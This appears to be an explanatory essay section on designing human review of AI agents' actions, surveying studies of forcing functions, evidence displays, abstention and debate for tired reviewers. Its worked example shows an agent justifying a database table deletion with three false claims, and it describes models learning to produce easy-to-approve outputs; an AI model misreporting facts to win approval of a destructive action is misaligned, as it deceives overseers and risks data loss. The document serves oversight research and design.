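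People who rarely make decisions may lose the ability to make them well. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for humans to maintain their skills and attention. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither work measures how much practice an overseer needs. Mammogram readers in England have a minimum caseload of 5,000 women a year, but there is no equivalent for people who approve an agent's actions.

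The loss of practice matters most when control returns to the user. If Claude Code's check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the tool switches back to manual approval. The user then has to judge individual commands in a session that has already gone wrong, possibly after hours without reading any.

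## How a case should be presented for review

The way a tool presents a request affects whether the reviewer notices a mistake. The tool can hold back the AI's answer until the reviewer has given their own, show evidence instead of an argument, show how uncertain the AI is, or present arguments against the AI's answer. Researchers have tested all four, mostly on rested people who had plenty of time.

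### Judging before seeing the advice

Reviewers can commit to their own answer before they see the AI's view, then change it if they wish. This order should weaken *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number or verdict one sees, and make disagreements with the AI harder to overlook.

The best test on hurried people is the second puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which participants under time pressure followed bad advice less often if they made their own judgment before seeing the advice. Without timers, the order made no significant difference. The procedure therefore helped most under pressure, which is encouraging and fits the luggage-screening experiment, where a shorter time limit did no harm when the advice came after the inspection.

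Under time pressure, judging first added 14 seconds per puzzle and hardly changed average accuracy. Someone with 29 puzzles to finish would need about 27 minutes instead of 20. An employer who adds this step without allowing more time may get careless first answers.

Judging a case before seeing the advice may also help only some people. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into those who followed bad advice more often and those who followed it less. Under time pressure, the first group scored 70% on hard puzzles when they judged first and 55% when the advice came first. The second group were about as accurate either way, and on hard puzzles they were faster when the advice came first. This comparison was exploratory and the groups were small, but people's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the next ten. A company could therefore use planted errors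 to find the reviewers who need to judge first.

People who judge a case before seeing the AI's suggestion don't necessarily read the explanation that follows. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, all participants judged first, and in 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion before giving a final answer. If a reviewer's first answer is a careless "approve", an AI that agrees will only confirm it.

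In medicine, it may matter less whether the reviewer or the AI answers first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses in either order. The tool should also hide the reviewer's first answer from the AI, so that the AI's opinion stays independent. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that a clinician's mistaken view can lead an AI to give wrong advice.

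### Delays and explanations on request

Judging first is one kind of *cognitive forcing function*, an interruption meant to make people think instead of accepting the first answer that comes to mind. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

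Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. Their participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but a quarter of the time it failed to recognise the right ingredient. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table shows the results when the AI was wrong.

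| | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | |

Forcing undid a little under half of the harm. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a one-click button.

Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt when the AI was right. Accuracy on those meals, worked out from the averages, fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The gain and the loss nearly cancelled out because a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong. If only 5% were wrong, forcing would gain about one correct answer in every 100 cases and lose nearly five. It would then be worthwhile only if a missed error did much more harm than a false alarm.

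Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts. Showing only part of an explanation, to make them work out the rest, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but showing the full explanation reduced it more.

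In the psychiatric study, forcing failed particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy it, but their result depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient, but only the people who enjoy thinking improved significantly at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. A lasting dislike of effort isn't the same as tiredness, so these results only weakly suggest that forcing may work less well late in a shift.

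### Evidence in place of an argument

Reviewers can agree with the conclusion of an argument they are shown, or use sources to reach their own. Jain and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 280 sentences where their AI was least confident, with about 72 raters in each group. One group worked unaided, one saw the AI's search results with selected quotations, and another also saw its reasoning and verdicts.

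The table treats a rater who contradicts a wrong AI verdict as catching an error and one who contradicts a right verdict as raising a false alarm. The d′ and c columns follow from those rates. (The 45% is an estimate from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.)

| Raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
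| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The reasoning and verdicts mostly made raters more likely to agree. The quotations alone made them better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, though the small gain on wrong verdicts could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose from 67.3% with no help to 73.3% with quotations. That improvement was statistically significant, but accuracy with quotations was not significantly higher than with the full argument.

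Software had checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so raters could trust that the AI had not invented it. A quotation could still be irrelevant or come from a bad source.

Every kind of help slowed the raters down. Quoted evidence slowed them more than some of the other kinds did, perhaps because people opened the sources. Jain and colleagues had also told the raters to put quality before quantity. A rater with a quota might skim the quotations and lose the benefit, but nobody has tested this.

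The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters scored 74.1% on these sentences, and quotations no longer helped significantly. Showing the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Doubling the hourly pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy did not change their over-reliance on the argument and verdict, although larger rewards had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment. An employer should therefore test a display on its own reviewers, and again once they have experience.

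*Show me the evidence* (2026), another fact-checking experiment, found that people engaged with sources much more when the sources appeared beside the AI's answer than with the usual links. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

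### Uncertainty, abstention and opposing arguments

Showing reviewers the AI's confidence has done little to help them, though it takes only a second to read and is meant to let them save their effort for doubtful cases. In the meal experiment, a warning that the AI was unsure worked no better than the explanation alone. Jain and colleagues' raters did worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw its verdict with a confidence score than when they had no help, even though the scores were fairly accurate. Confidence was more useful for deciding which sentences people should rate. When the AI handled the sentences it was confident about and raters given quotations handled the rest, they were right 91.3% of the time together, against 87.7% for the AI alone.

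An AI can also *abstain*, or give no advice, on some cases. The reviewer then has no wrong argument to accept in those cases and fewer recommendations to evaluate overall. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions. For some participants, the AI abstained on two of the middle decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two.

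Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, 53% accepted the AI's later advice if it had abstained earlier, compared with 38% if it had always advised. They also reported less mental effort after abstention. Among the rest, acceptance was slightly lower after abstention (68% against 73%), but the difference was not significant. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline among the self-rated experts, who otherwise accepted less and less advice over only eight decisions.

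That was a good outcome because the advice was always sound. Abstention could do harm if it also makes experts more receptive to a wrong justification, which Wolczynski and colleagues did not test. Their AI also abstained at random. A real system would abstain when it was unsure, so reviewers would still see its confident mistakes, along with arguments for them.

Reviewers can be shown the case for and against so that one fluent argument does not go unanswered. Jain and colleagues gave some raters two complete AI outputs, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters were not misled when the AI's own verdict was wrong, but they gained nothing when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided raters. They had twice as much text as any other group and may have ignored it.

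Jain and colleagues note that debate between AIs has helped human judges mainly when the AIs know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a passage the judge can't read. A reviewer with no time to read a script is in a similar position, so debate might help them more than it helped the raters. But two 100-word arguments take about 50 seconds to read. A single line giving the best objection ("last night's backup failed") would be quicker, though this too is untested.

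### Procedures that demand effort

Most of these procedures work by making people think harder, which tired or hurried people are least able to do. A forcing function leaves C, the effort of checking in the earlier inequality, as high as before and tries to make the reviewer check anyway. A reviewer who can't or won't make that effort can still complete the steps without checking, by giving any first answer, looking away for 30 seconds, or clicking the button without reading. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* also warns that too much disruption can add to cognitive load.

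The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, so it can't show how people respond after dozens of forced answers in a day. Swaroop and colleagues showed that judging first can work under time pressure, but their participants were free to take the extra 14 seconds. No experiments seem to have tested any of these procedures with people who were short of sleep. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and provide little evidence about how people oversee agents at work.

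The alternative is to make checking easier, as the highlighted routes did in the maze experiments. The sleepy students in the life-support simulation could also open the readings they needed with one click. These studies suggest that a tired reviewer may still check if the check is short and the evidence is easy to get to.

### A request to delete a database table

Suppose an AI agent asks to delete a table from a company's database and gives this reason:

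> The table orders_2024 is a leftover copy from the March migration. The main orders table now holds all its records, no service reads from it, and last night's backup includes it. Deleting it will free storage and prevent confusion.

The paragraph takes about ten seconds to read and sounds responsible. To check it, the reviewer would have to compare two tables, search the access logs and open the backup log, which might take six minutes. The tool could show this instead:

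| | |
|---|---|
| Command | `DROP TABLE orders_2024` |
| Rows it would delete | 48,210 |
| Rows missing from the main orders table | 1,940 |
| Last read | 4 minutes ago, by the invoicing service |
| Latest backup containing this table | 9 days old (last night's backup failed) |

All three of the agent's factual claims are false, and the reviewer can see this in half a minute.

Suppose that 2% of such requests are harmful, a check finds 80% of the harmful ones, and each one that gets through takes 300 minutes to repair. A check then saves an average of 2% × 80% × 300 = 4.8 minutes, so a six-minute check isn't worthwhile but a half-minute check easily is. The shorter check would still be worthwhile if tiredness made every minute of checking feel like two.

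The table helps only if software takes the figures directly from the database, the logs and the backup system. If the agent fills it in, the table is another explanation that may be wrong. The choice of facts also matters, because "Last backup: successful" could be true and still mislead the reviewer if the backup had skipped the database table in question.

Reviewers who see the same five lines with every request may also stop reading them, so the tool should highlight only unusual values. Better still, it could block any deletion without a recent backup. The reviewer could then focus on questions software can't easily answer, such as whether the finance team needs those rows for an audit. The agent's reasons may help with that question, but they should come below the facts.

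Nobody has compared these two displays, so the expected benefit is an extrapolation from studies that used maze and fact-checking tasks. A company could compare them by planting the same wrong requests in both formats at the start and end of a shift.

### Supporting the overseer's judgment

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires, because people who mostly approve become less attentive and get out of practice. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve whatever sounds fluent, developers train models on those approvals, and the models learn to produce outputs that are easy to skim and approve. This position paper gives reasons for its proposals but reports no new experiment.

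Several proposals concern the moment of decision:

- Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or choose whether and when to see it at all.
- At high-stakes moments, the tool asks a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"
- Before a consequential step, the agent waits for explicit verification, and may offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.
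- Reviewers see a finished unit of work as one set of changes, after software has checked whatever needs no judgment.

Mitchell and colleagues combine these with breaks, rotation, planted errors, regular practice without AI, and a rule that nobody oversees work they would benefit from approving. They point out that many of these measures keep working when the reviewer's judgment is failing. That is a good test for the other proposals too. A question about evidence does badly on this test because a tired reviewer can type "none" and continue. Explicit verification does better if it requires the reviewer to look at the facts, for example by typing the number of rows the command would delete. That would show they had seen the number, though not that they had thought about it.

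Other proposals are to detect failing judgment from reviewers' behaviour. Warning signs include reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and a reviewer no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. Shorter reviews are an ambiguous sign, since the English mammogram readers sped up considerably over a session without a significant change in the cancers they found. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever it measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the prompt open and do something else.

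They also propose checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. This proposal is the most specific to wrong justifications, and it is untested.

A practical objection to this friction is that people dislike it and find ways around it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment on reading medical images, people who judged the images before seeing the AI's advice gave the AI an average rating of 2.5 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 from people who saw the advice at once. Swaroop and colleagues report that the two groups spent about the same time on the task. Most Claude Code users have switched off at least some of their permission prompts, and a developer who can do that probably won't put up with a compulsory 30-second wait.

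However, people's preferences are a poor guide to which designs protect them from the AI's mistakes. In the meal experiment, people handled those mistakes best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its review screen by user satisfaction might well choose the one with which reviewers miss the most errors.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using friction only where it is likely to improve the decision. If judging first adds 14 seconds per request, it takes about 47 minutes a day for 200 requests, but just over two minutes for the ten with the highest stakes. An employer can require this step of a review team, but developers who oversee their own agents can usually turn it off, so they are more likely to keep a display that makes checking quicker.
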